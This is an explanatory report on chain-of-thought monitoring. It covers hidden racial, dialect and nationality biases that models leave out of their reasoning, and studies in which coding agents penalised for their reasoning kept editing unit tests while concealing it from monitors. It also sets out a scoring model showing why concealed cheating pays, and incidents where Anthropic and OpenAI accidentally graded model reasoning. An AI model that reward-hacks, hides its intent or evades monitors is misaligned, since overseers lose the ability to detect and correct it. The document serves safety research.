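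To see what human feedback changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They scored the adjectives each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the question mentioned race openly, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect suggested race, the average barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The gap between the two averages grew, but only because the associations improved when race was mentioned openly. Of the three explanations set out at the start, this looks like the one in which the proxy was always in use. The two models may also differ in ways other than human feedback.

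Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found something closer to a shift. They compared versions of Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. They tested each version openly, by asking whether it agreed that "black" is related to, say, a revolver, and indirectly, by asking it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

| Measure | Before alignment | After alignment |
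|---|---|---|
| Agrees openly with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Matches "black" with the negative word (unbiased: 50%) | 64.1% | 91.4% |

To explain the increase, Sun and colleagues looked at the activations of a smaller version of the same model. Before alignment, the model represented "black" in these questions about equally as a race and as a colour. After alignment, it mostly represented it as a colour. They think this kept the model's safety training from taking effect. When they inserted activations from a sentence plainly about race, biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

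The test words are ambiguous, so this result may not show that alignment hides prejudice. A model that links "black" to guilt may be treating the word as a colour and repeating an old metaphor about darkness. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model's biased matches fell to 38.5%, below the neutral 50%. That fits the studies of CVs, which also contain names and in which most recent models lean towards Black candidates.

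It also helps explain why the remedies seem to conflict. Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making the model more aware of race, while Karvonen and Marks reduced it by neutralising that awareness. The model in Sun and colleagues' word test missed the racial meaning, so it didn't apply what it had learned about avoiding stereotypes. In the hiring test, the model recognised race from names or colleges and used it in its decisions.

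More recent work suggests dialect prejudice has persisted. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten models on judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten associated both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. But standard Nigerian English did better than standard American English for tenants and worse as the relationship became more personal. Since both Nigerian varieties point to the same nationality and race, the models must also be reacting to a dialect's prestige.

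Alignment may not remove even open bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that open bias remained pronounced after safety training, and that labelling the dialect made it worse. Alignment may also add prejudice. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that reward models, the programs often used in place of human raters, frequently score texts in African American English lower than other texts.

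### Rewarding a model for approving Canadians

None of these before-and-after comparisons examined written reasoning. In *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), Arditi and colleagues trained a new bias into a model and checked whether its written reasoning would reveal it. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, and fictional loan applicants with an age, sex, nationality, education, occupation, income and expenses. The correct answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American, but the prompt never disclosed this rule. Training rewarded correct answers and correct formatting, and neither rewarded nor penalised the content of the reasoning.

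The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. It mentioned nationality in its reasoning in 42.8% of responses before training and 43.9% afterwards, usually while summarising the application, but never gave it as a reason. Instead, it interpreted applicants' finances differently depending on nationality. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it treated a yearly shortfall of $1,090 as a minor concern for a Canadian and a serious risk for an American.

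These slanted accounts seem to help produce the decisions. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning never mentioned nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and had the model decide again from the original reasoning. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. The model's description of the shortfall works like a proxy for nationality, since it depends on nationality and influences the decision. The shortfall itself can't be a proxy, because the experimenters assigned it independently of nationality.

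A commenter on the study suggested a more modest interpretation, in which the model may settle on an answer as soon as it sees the nationality, write excuses for it, and then take the verdict from the excuses because they are a convenient record. Arditi largely agreed. When he let the model continue reasoning after the switch, 75% of the decisions stayed the same, so the model could sometimes correct itself.

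The loan task came from an earlier experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025). A model rewrote each application without naming the nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. A detector inspected the rewrites to enforce the ban. The model learned to write more favourable descriptions for one nationality than the other. Arditi and colleagues found a similar slant without a detector, so inspection isn't necessary to produce it. The detector may still have made the slant more useful to the model by stopping it from naming the nationality.

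The model didn't state the rule because training by reward can only strengthen what a model already does, and this one never justified a loan decision by nationality before training. Arditi and colleagues saw signs of this when they tried rules based on other attributes, such as age and education. After training, the model cited an attribute somewhat more often if citing it had tended to accompany right answers before training, and somewhat less often if citing it had tended to accompany wrong ones. The changes were mostly small, even though the decisions now depended almost entirely on the attribute.

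The experiment shows that a model rewarded only for its decisions can keep omitting factors that influence them, but it can't explain why the model omitted them in the first place. Developers had already tuned Qwen to avoid open prejudice, and the study covers only one small model. Arcuschin and colleagues also compared QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with a related model trained on examples. On loan decisions, the mention check removed 97.0% of candidate factors for one and 97.2% for the other, and the pipeline flagged the same number of unmentioned factors in each. Training a model to reason apparently did not make it more likely to mention what influenced its decisions.

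### Whether the models had anything to hide

Developers may have wanted these preferences, or at least not minded them. A company worried about accusations of racism might accept a model that leans slightly towards Black and female candidates, and might prefer that the model not state this preference. The reversal that Gao and colleagues found is what one would expect if developers had overcorrected an old bias.

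The evidence for this is indirect. The models treated the groups almost equally in the simple tests that earlier researchers had used, which suggests that developers were aiming for equal treatment and achieved it mainly in familiar situations. A company also has no obvious reason to want a preference for Chinese men in Singapore or a penalty for African American English. In the study by Karvonen and Marks, race and sex affected the decisions even though the prompts explicitly forbade using them, so the models went against the user's instructions regardless of what the developer wanted.

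But the objection limits what these studies can show about AI safety. If developers never seriously tried to remove a preference, a model's failure to mention it is weak evidence of how models handle behavior their developers have worked hard to prevent.

A second difficulty is that a factor can influence a decision without being stated, even when nothing pressures the model to hide it. A name can shift a model's answer during the calculations that produce a single word, without any written reasoning. Arditi and colleagues applied no pressure to the reasoning, yet their model's real rule never appeared in what it wrote. This counts as concealment, but it doesn't require an intention to deceive.

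Researchers could adapt the experiment suggested for jury strikes to test whether inspection makes a model even less likely to mention forbidden reasons. They would tell the model in only half of the runs that an auditor will read its reasoning. None of these studies did this. The researchers read the explanations afterwards, without having given the models any particular indication that they would.

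Karvonen and Marks suggest that whether a language model's written reasoning shows how it reached a decision may depend on the task. Screening a CV is easy enough that the model can reach a verdict without writing out its reasoning, then give a respectable reason. A harder task may force it to write down the steps it actually relies on. A coding agent that has to plan how to cheat on its tests is therefore more likely to reveal the plan. A developer who penalises the agent for revealing it adds a pressure that was absent from the Canadian loan experiment.

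## Penalising a coding agent for what it writes in its reasoning

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported what happened when OpenAI added this pressure, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Their coding agents were language models that alternated between writing out their reasoning, viewing files and editing them. In each task, the agent was given a small body of code and had to make a set of unit tests pass. Unit tests are short programs that check whether other code does what it should. Training rewarded the agent for passing the tests, so it could also earn the reward by tampering with them. Exploiting the scoring like this is called reward hacking, and a plan to do it is the forbidden reason here.

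### What the monitor gained from the reasoning

The first part of the study involved no penalty. While OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced reasoning model, two hacks spread to nearly all the tasks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. Both left recognisable text in the code, so Baker and colleagues could find them with a simple search and use the results to grade two monitors. Both used GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent. One monitor saw only the agent's actions and final outputs, and the other also read its reasoning.

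| Share of hacks caught | Actions only | Actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both hacks together | 60% | 95% |

The monitor without the reasoning therefore missed eight times as many hacks. It was only slightly more precise: 81% of the attempts it flagged contained one of the two hacks, against 77% for the other monitor. These percentages understate the precision of both monitors, because the monitors checked for any kind of cheating and some of their other flags were probably correct.

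The agent often stated its plan explicitly. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary of the study, gives "Let's hack" as an example. But the 95% figure applies to two hacks simple enough to find with a text search. Baker and colleagues say they had come across few hacks that the monitor missed, but had not looked for them systematically.

### Making the monitor part of the score

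If a monitor can recognise a plan to cheat, a developer might use it to train the agent not to make such plans. To test this, Baker and colleagues let a less advanced agent edit the tests and the testing software, although they had instructed it not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed every test with the agent's changes to the tests in place but failed at least one after they undid those changes. They did not count other kinds of cheating, such as code that only returns the answers a test expects. They checked by inspection that editing the tests was the exploit the agent learned most easily.

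A baseline agent earned its reward during training by passing the tests. It cheated more and more as training went on, and it wrote openly about the cheating in its reasoning. By halfway through, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost all of the cheating. A second agent earned its reward only if it passed the tests and did not trigger this monitor.

The penalised agent produced more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In OpenAI's example, the agent reasons about plausible causes of a bug, then edits a test so that it can't fail. Researchers call this obfuscation, meaning that the agent has learned in training to hide its misconduct behind a harmless-looking chain of thought. A developer relying only on the monitor would have concluded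 that the cheating had almost stopped.

Baker and colleagues also used the monitor to filter finished work. They let each agent attempt a task up to 32 times and kept the first attempt the monitor accepted. Midway through training, the baseline agent often failed to produce an acceptable attempt because it cheated so often and wrote about it in its reasoning. The penalised agent always produced one. But from about a quarter of the way through training, the penalised agent's accepted attempts contained more and more cheating, while the baseline agent's stayed mostly clean. The monitor therefore remained useful for filtering the baseline agent's work, but left many tasks without an accepted attempt.

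OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning of their most capable models, because it would be hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent. It gave this advice even though light pressure seemed to help. Developers who don't want users to see unfiltered reasoning can have a separate model summarise it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company put no direct pressure on the reasoning of those two models because of the risk of hidden intent. Some developers have since graded the reasoning of released models by accident.

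### When concealed cheating scores highest

A simple version of the penalised reward shows why both effects can occur together. An attempt earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses some amount if the monitor flags it:

expected score = chance of passing − penalty × chance that the monitor flags the attempt.

Suppose an agent can solve a hard task honestly 40% of the time. If it cheats openly, it passes 95% of the time and the monitor flags 95% of its attempts. If it cheats while its reasoning looks harmless, it passes 90% of the time and the monitor flags 5%, the same share as for honest work.

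| Approach | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.35 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.85 |

Without a penalty, open cheating scores highest, so the agent gains nothing by hiding it. With any penalty above about 0.06, concealed cheating scores higher than open cheating. Honest work overtakes open cheating only at a penalty of about 0.61. It never overtakes concealed cheating, because the monitor flags honest work and concealed cheating equally often. The penalty therefore lowers both scores by the same amount, and concealed cheating stays 0.50 ahead.

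If the monitor still flagged some of the concealed cheating, say 30% of attempts, a penalty above 2 would make honest work the best choice instead. Honest work also scores higher on easy tasks. With a penalty of 1, an agent that can solve a task 98% of the time scores 0.93 for honest work and 0.85 for concealed cheating. OpenAI's rule was much like a penalty of 1, since a flag cancelled the reward for passing. So it isn't surprising that the penalised agent did more honest work on some tasks and kept cheating on others.

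The same numbers can explain why early training looked like pure improvement. Reinforcement learning mostly makes attempts that score above average more likely. Suppose that among 100 early attempts at the hard task, 60 are honest, 39 cheat openly and one happens to cheat without showing it in its reasoning. With a penalty of 1, the average score is about 0.22. Honest work scores 0.35, so it becomes more common, mainly by replacing open cheating. The concealed attempt scores far above average, but it is too rare to show up in the results.

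Suppose that later there are still 60 honest attempts, but 20 cheat openly and 20 conceal it. The average has risen to 0.38, so honest work is now below average and further training makes it less common. In this example, honest work falls below average once concealed cheating is more than 0.7 times as common as open cheating. A developer could stop training before then, but would need some way other than the monitor to measure the cheating. Baker and colleagues could measure it only because they had built tasks in which they could undo the agent's edits.

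### Repeating the experiment on open models

OpenAI ran its study on its own models and systems, which outsiders could not examine. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced the effect on models that anyone can download, using one set of programming problems with honest solutions and one puzzle that rewards only cheating. Models trained with both a task reward and a monitor reward again learned to mislead the monitor. But simple detectors that read the models' internal activations, instead of their text, still caught most of the cheating.

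*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures for three tasks. In the first, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote short Python programs. It saw two tests, and the researchers held back a third to check whether the program worked. In the second, the model solved hard mathematics problems, but the scoring also accepted any negative number as correct. In the third, a related model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language, and received a reward for any valid Lean, even if its meaning was nothing like the original's.

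| Task and reward | Cheating | Genuine successes | Monitor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, task reward only | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% |
| Python, monitor added | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% |
| Mathematics, task reward only | 99.1% | 0.6% | 31.9% |
| Mathematics, monitor added | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| Lean, task reward only | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| Lean, monitor added | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

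The Python results match OpenAI's. Adding the monitor reduced cheating and increased genuine successes, but it made the monitor useless. Anwar and colleagues measured its accuracy at almost exactly 28%, which is what a monitor that never flagged anything would score when 72% of attempts cheat. The penalised model also showed the same early improvement, cheating less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then going back to cheating as it learned to evade the monitor.

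The reward worked almost as in the example above. A program earned 1 point for passing the two visible tests, and the reasoning earned 1 point if the monitor found no sign of cheating and lost 1 if it did. Honest success and concealed cheating were therefore both worth 2 points, an honest failure 1, and open cheating 0. A model that can't solve a problem honestly scores higher by cheating unnoticed than by trying and failing.

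In the other two tasks, the models' reasoning often looked like a genuine attempt at the problem while their answers exploited the flaw, even without the monitor in the reward. The model that approved Canadian loan applicants did something similar when its training rewarded only its decisions. Concealment can therefore occur without penalties, although penalties made it worse in both of the other tasks. In Lean, they also nearly eliminated genuine successes.

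The result also depends on the monitor. For the mathematics task, Anwar and colleagues used a different model as the monitor and gave it a careful description of the flaw and of what counts as ordinary mathematics. In two of three training runs, cheating stayed low and the trained model solved far more problems than it did with the task reward alone. In the third run, the trained model evaded this monitor too and cheated on nearly every problem.

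Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found a similar split with a different monitor, which calculated a suspicion score by testing the model on parts of its own reasoning. They trained a model against two versions of this score, three times each. All six runs ended with a median score of zero, but the model cheated on 9% to 16% of attempts in three runs and on 88% to 94% in the other three. Within each version, the runs differed only in their random starting conditions. Zhou and Tao could distinguish the runs with low cheating rates from those with high rates only by running the model's programs on tests it had not seen.

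### Penalties on the answer that reach the reasoning

OpenAI's advice depends on developers being able to grade a model's answers and leave its reasoning alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and other institutions, explains why this might work. Training rewards reasoning only for leading to a good answer, so the reasoning may still reveal an intention to misbehave that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

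*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) shows that this separation can fail. Training against a monitor that sees only the final output can still make the reasoning less revealing, in two ways. First, the same model writes both texts, so if it learns to make its answers look safe, it may make its reasoning look safe too. Second, the reasoning comes before the answer and influences it. Harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces that reasoning.

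*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) shows this spillover in an earlier, small experiment. A small model faced a puzzle that it could pass only by tampering with the program that checked its answer or by reading the solution in that program. Another model, acting as judge, penalised it whenever the explanation accompanying its actions mentioned reading the program. The judge never saw the model's reasoning, but the reasoning also came to mention reading the program less often, even though the model kept reading it.

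The note's first proposed remedy is to use one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, and to train only the answer model with the penalty. In a version of the experiment that penalised a single phrase, this kept the phrase more common in the reasoning in 5 of 10 runs.

In the comments on *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, one of its authors describes a second remedy, which changes what training gives the reasoning credit for. Write T for the reward for doing the task and P for the penalty on the answer. Let R be the adjustment to the model that would make its reasoning more likely next time, and A the adjustment that would make its answer more likely. Ordinary training applies the whole score to both:

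change = (T − P) × R + (T − P) × A.

The remedy removes the penalty from the first term:

change = T × R + (T − P) × A.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for solving the puzzle and loses 1 for admitting in its answer how it did so. The points cancel, so ordinary training does not strengthen the candid reasoning that led to the solution. The altered rule strengthens that reasoning in full and still discourages the admission. It addresses the influence of the reasoning on the answer, but not habits that carry over because one model writes both, so the author suggests combining the rule with separate models. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that two mitigations, one for each mechanism, improved the balance between task performance and monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought.

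Concealment can also spread to tasks outside training. Zhou and Tao cite Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) as showing that this can happen even when developers penalise only the output. In experiments of this kind, small models learned to exploit leaked hints in several types of multiple-choice question without mentioning the hints. They then did the same with a type of question they had not seen in training, and with medical questions where the hint was a user's dangerous false belief. A developer who penalises reasoning in one narrow area might therefore lose the ability to monitor others. But the models could follow the hints without reasoning about them, and the effect varied in strength across combinations of tasks.

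### Whether the experiments build in the result

Rohin Shah gave several reasons for caution in a comment on the research note. The model could cheat with little or no reasoning, it trained on only one task, and it could never earn the reward honestly. He also described the reward as "deliberately designed to cause obfuscation" and pointed out that the penalty lowered the model's success rate from 93.8% to 82.6%. This drop could mean that a model performs worse when it conceals its cheating, or that the penalty prevented some of the cheating.

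A member of the team behind the note accepted these caveats but replied that they had not had to search hard for the effect. In a run four times as long, the reasoning revealed even less and the success rate recovered to 87%. Another commenter, Tomek Korbak, expected spillover to weaken in larger models and in those with more reasoning training. The note tested only one small model, so its results can't show whether he is right.

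Parts of Shah's criticism apply to the other studies. Anwar and colleagues first trained their Python model on examples of cheating, and their instructions for the mathematics task hinted that negative answers would earn more. These choices made cheating likely but did not make concealment certain, as the two good runs with the better monitor show. OpenAI's tasks came from the training of its real models and had honest solutions, but Baker and colleagues deliberately left the tests editable. *The Obfuscation Atlas* used a more realistic coding task where cheating arose naturally. It trained models against a detector that read their internal activations, and some became honest while others learned to conceal their cheating. This suggests that the effect is not confined to contrived tasks, and that the detectors that still worked in *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* might stop working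 if developers trained models against them.

The objection about easy cheating is harder to answer, because editing a test takes no planning and the agent loses little by leaving it out of its reasoning. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this, and OpenAI adds that such crude cheating could escape detection only because the experiment's monitor read the reasoning and not the actions. In Anwar and colleagues' Python task, the original model solved 69.4% of the training problems with written reasoning and 68.4% without, so it hardly needed the reasoning that the monitor was reading.

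Anwar and colleagues also tried equations that their models needed to work through in writing. They rewarded a model both for solving the equations and for making a monitor predict that the model's answers would be wrong. Concealment lowered the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters from almost 100% to about 60%, but a model with 7 billion parameters misled the monitor and still scored well. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that difficult tasks may give a monitor less protection against being misled as models improve.

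### Concealment, measured against a baseline

The OpenAI result is mainly concealment. The agent still followed the forbidden plan and edited tests, and only its account of what it was doing changed. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* also found concealment, since a model can replace penalised wording with other wording while keeping the same method.

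Unlike most of the legal cases, this evidence includes a baseline agent, which was not penalised. Both agents had the same tasks and the same instruction not to edit the tests, and the same monitor read their reasoning. Only the penalty differed, so the penalty, not the instruction or the monitoring, removed the cheating from the penalised agent's reasoning. Studies of *Batson* have no such comparison. The effect is less clear-cut in Anwar and colleagues' figures for mathematics and Lean, because their unpenalised models already concealed much of their cheating. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training can repair most of the damage, so it may not be permanent.

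The penalised agent may also have partly switched to other exploits. Baker and colleagues counted only cheating that involved changing the tests, so they would have recorded such a switch as a fall in cheating, and perhaps even as a genuine solution. They checked by inspection which exploit was easiest to learn, but that doesn't rule out a switch under the penalty.

Baker and colleagues raise a similar concern about the frontier model, whose reasoning they monitored but did not penalise. When the monitor flagged a hack, OpenAI's staff fixed the flaw that made it possible. When the monitor missed one, the flaw stayed open and training could go on rewarding the hack. Over time this might push a model towards hacks that a monitor can't recognise, much as forbidding zip codes pushes a lending model towards less obvious proxies. They had found no evidence of this when they published the study.

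## Released models whose reasoning was graded by accident

Baker and colleagues deliberately penalised their coding agent's reasoning, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since discovered that they had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models.

In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the programs that calculate rewards read the model's chain of thought. The error affected about 8% of the episodes (attempts at a task) in the model's reinforcement learning. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of scientific and technical problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

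Access to the reasoning doesn't affect the score if a program only checks, for example, whether a spreadsheet has the right total. But in some episodes the reasoning went to preference models, which score responses roughly as human raters would and might mark down a response whose reasoning proposes cutting a corner. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. It thinks the error may plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason without writing its thoughts down, or to keep secrets.

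*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes two earlier incidents in which a model's chain of thought (CoT) was exposed to grading. A separate error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Before that, Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had no clear policy on whether to avoid doing so.

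Redwood argues that Anthropic could have caught the largest error by reading 100 random samples of what the reward programs received. The arithmetic supports this, since if 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the smaller Opus 4.6 error. Redwood also suggests that developers change only the reasoning and check whether the score changes, much like swapping the names on a CV.

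Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview does not depend much on reading the model's reasoning. The company has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text is complete and accurate. It claims only that if a topic is missing from Mythos Preview's reasoning text, the model is probably not working through that topic in many successive steps. In one test, replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt the model's performance in mathematics, so the model was not storing information in the exact wording.

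The model could still have short thoughts that it doesn't write down. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, tools that examine the model's internal workings indicated that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this down. No evidence so far connects these unwritten suspicions to the grading error.

### What OpenAI's checks could miss

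OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake in May 2026. It had built a system to detect graded reasoning, scanned past training runs, and found that some language models used as graders had been able to read recent models' reasoning. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake.

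OpenAI looked for damage in several ways. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't see it but had slightly different instructions agreed with each other. OpenAI also measured monitorability during the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. It reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on the score. It also tested how much training it takes to change particular properties of a model's reasoning, such as how confident it sounds. The amounts it tried did not change them, and all but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

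Redwood largely accepts OpenAI's conclusion that the accident probably did little harm. It estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. Its main objection is that OpenAI's checks would detect a large, general change in the models' reasoning but could miss the loss of one rare kind of statement.

Suppose that in 0.1% of the attempts the affected grader scored, GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote that it wanted power for itself, and that the grader lowered the score only in those cases. The penalty would then reach

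1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review prints a figure ten times higher.) Over the course of training, the model might learn to stop writing such things while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same.

The comparison of graders wouldn't reveal this. Redwood thinks that two graders with slightly different instructions might easily disagree in 3% of cases, so an extra 0.1% would be indistinguishable from noise. The monitorability score might not change either, because a monitor could still answer the test questions. Even a direct search could fail. A statement that appears in one of every thousand responses would turn up about twice on average in a sample of 2,000, but about 13% of such samples would contain none.

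Whether so few penalties could teach the model anything depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI keeps confidential. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes), and fifteen in a million of those would be 150 million. Redwood also considers a grader whose scores change in 1% of cases because it can see the reasoning. That would affect up to 1.5 billion tokens, which may well be more training than in nearly all the published research on how quickly such pressure damages reasoning. The comparison is less secure for the rare statement about power, which involves a tenth as many tokens. However, Redwood expects that the grader affected in 1% of cases would probably have lowered the monitorability score if it had done serious damage.

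The argument shows a gap in the evidence, not that anything went wrong. Redwood puts the chance that the grading taught these models to suppress such statements at about 3%. OpenAI's staff told Redwood the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough of the model's reasoning to notice if one attempt in a thousand mentioned a wish for power.

Even if the model had learned to leave out such statements, its reasoning would probably still reveal any harmful action it was planning. Developers would mainly lose early evidence of the model's goals. The loss could also spread to newer models, because OpenAI sometimes trains them on the outputs of older ones. Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat its experiments targeting rare statements like these. Redwood adds that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

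### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's next disclosure, was published with the model on 3 September and reports a much larger change, a substantial fall in monitorability compared with earlier models.

The tests come from an earlier study, *Monitoring Monitorability*. In some, researchers plant a hint and ask a monitor whether the hint influenced the model's answer. In others, the monitor judges whether a coding agent cheated. The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% would score 0.72, and one that flags everything or nothing would score 0.

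Most of Astra's fall comes from writing less. Its reasoning was often much shorter than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of the same length from the two models, the difference largely disappeared in several tests.

It remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions where a patient's opinion might sway the answer. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. In a coding test, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol was more open about bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

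Astra's answers and actions were more revealing than Sol's in some tests. In the test about patients' opinions, for example, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often. But a monitor with access to the reasoning, actions and answers still generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

Astra can also do more than Sol without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Astra on competition mathematics problems that it had to answer immediately. Astra could solve half of the problems that would take a skilled student about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve half of those that would take about 4 minutes. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

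In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's results for a range of recent models, which showed that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news article about the report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), puts Astra's figure for mathematics without written reasoning at about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 for models tested earlier.

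OpenAI asked Astra to do a coding task while secretly solving mathematics problems that it could solve only with written reasoning. A monitor that could see everything and was looking for unrelated mathematics detected it every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide long reasoning inside text about something else. Anthropic says something similar about Mythos Preview. But as models become able to do more without written reasoning, this limit applies to fewer tasks.

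### Control over what the reasoning contains

A model might also write at length but choose what to reveal. Researchers test this by giving a model a problem and telling it how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. OpenAI originally found that leading models were surprisingly bad at following these instructions, and took this as good news for monitoring. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with further training after the initial stage and with longer reasoning.

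Astra departs from that pattern. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the share of attempts that followed the instruction was:

| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

AISI used a different test and found a rise from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra, though control still weakened over longer stretches of reasoning. These tests measure what models can do when asked, and AISI's December report has no data on how often models shape their reasoning this way in ordinary use.

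The change during training is harder to explain than the difference between models. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's earlier work had found that further training reduced it. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the reasoning to a significant degree, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. It also found that control rose together with the ability to act or answer without written reasoning.

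A generally more capable model may be better at both, but that wouldn't explain why further training now increases control instead of reducing it. OpenAI's statement also covers only direct grading. Small experiments have shown that penalties on a model's answers can also affect its reasoning, so the reasoning could be under pressure even if no grader ever read it.

### What developers gain from tidier reasoning

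Commercial pressure could make reasoning less informative even if developers eliminate accidental grading. If users can read a model's reasoning, its developer will want it to be polite and free of embarrassing remarks, and grading it is an easy way to get that. Showing users a summary instead removes this reason to grade the reasoning, but outsiders then have to rely on the summary. When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

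Reasoning also takes time and costs money, so developers and customers both benefit when a model needs fewer tokens. But *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. A developer that rewards brevity could therefore make its model harder to monitor, even if it never penalizes the content of the reasoning.

A developer also wants its model to look safe. If two models cheat equally often but only one writes about it in its reasoning, that model will look worse to anyone who relies on the reasoning. Penalising a model for writing about its cheating would quickly make its record look better, but the penalised coding agent shows how misleading that improvement can be.

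Companies also have incentives to protect their models' reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes monitorable reasoning as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy, so OpenAI would lose a tool it relies on if that reasoning became harder to monitor. OpenAI has also decided, for now, not to offer customers a version of Astra that answers without reasoning. Anthropic relied less on its models' reasoning and so had less reason to protect it. Redwood Research thinks this helps explain why Anthropic didn't make preventing accidental grading a priority.

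Both companies have policies against grading reasoning, with some qualifications. Anthropic says it does not train against any monitor that reads a model's chain of thought or internal activations. For Mythos Preview it lists two exceptions, the technical error and some training examples that it selected from earlier models' transcripts using filters with access to the reasoning. Anthropic also acts on problems that its monitors find, so monitoring still influences training indirectly. To limit this influence, it builds a separate test for each problem, trains on material that differs from the test, and keeps the original monitors out of the process. Baker and colleagues had worried about a similar indirect effect when OpenAI's staff fixed only the flaws that a monitor had noticed.

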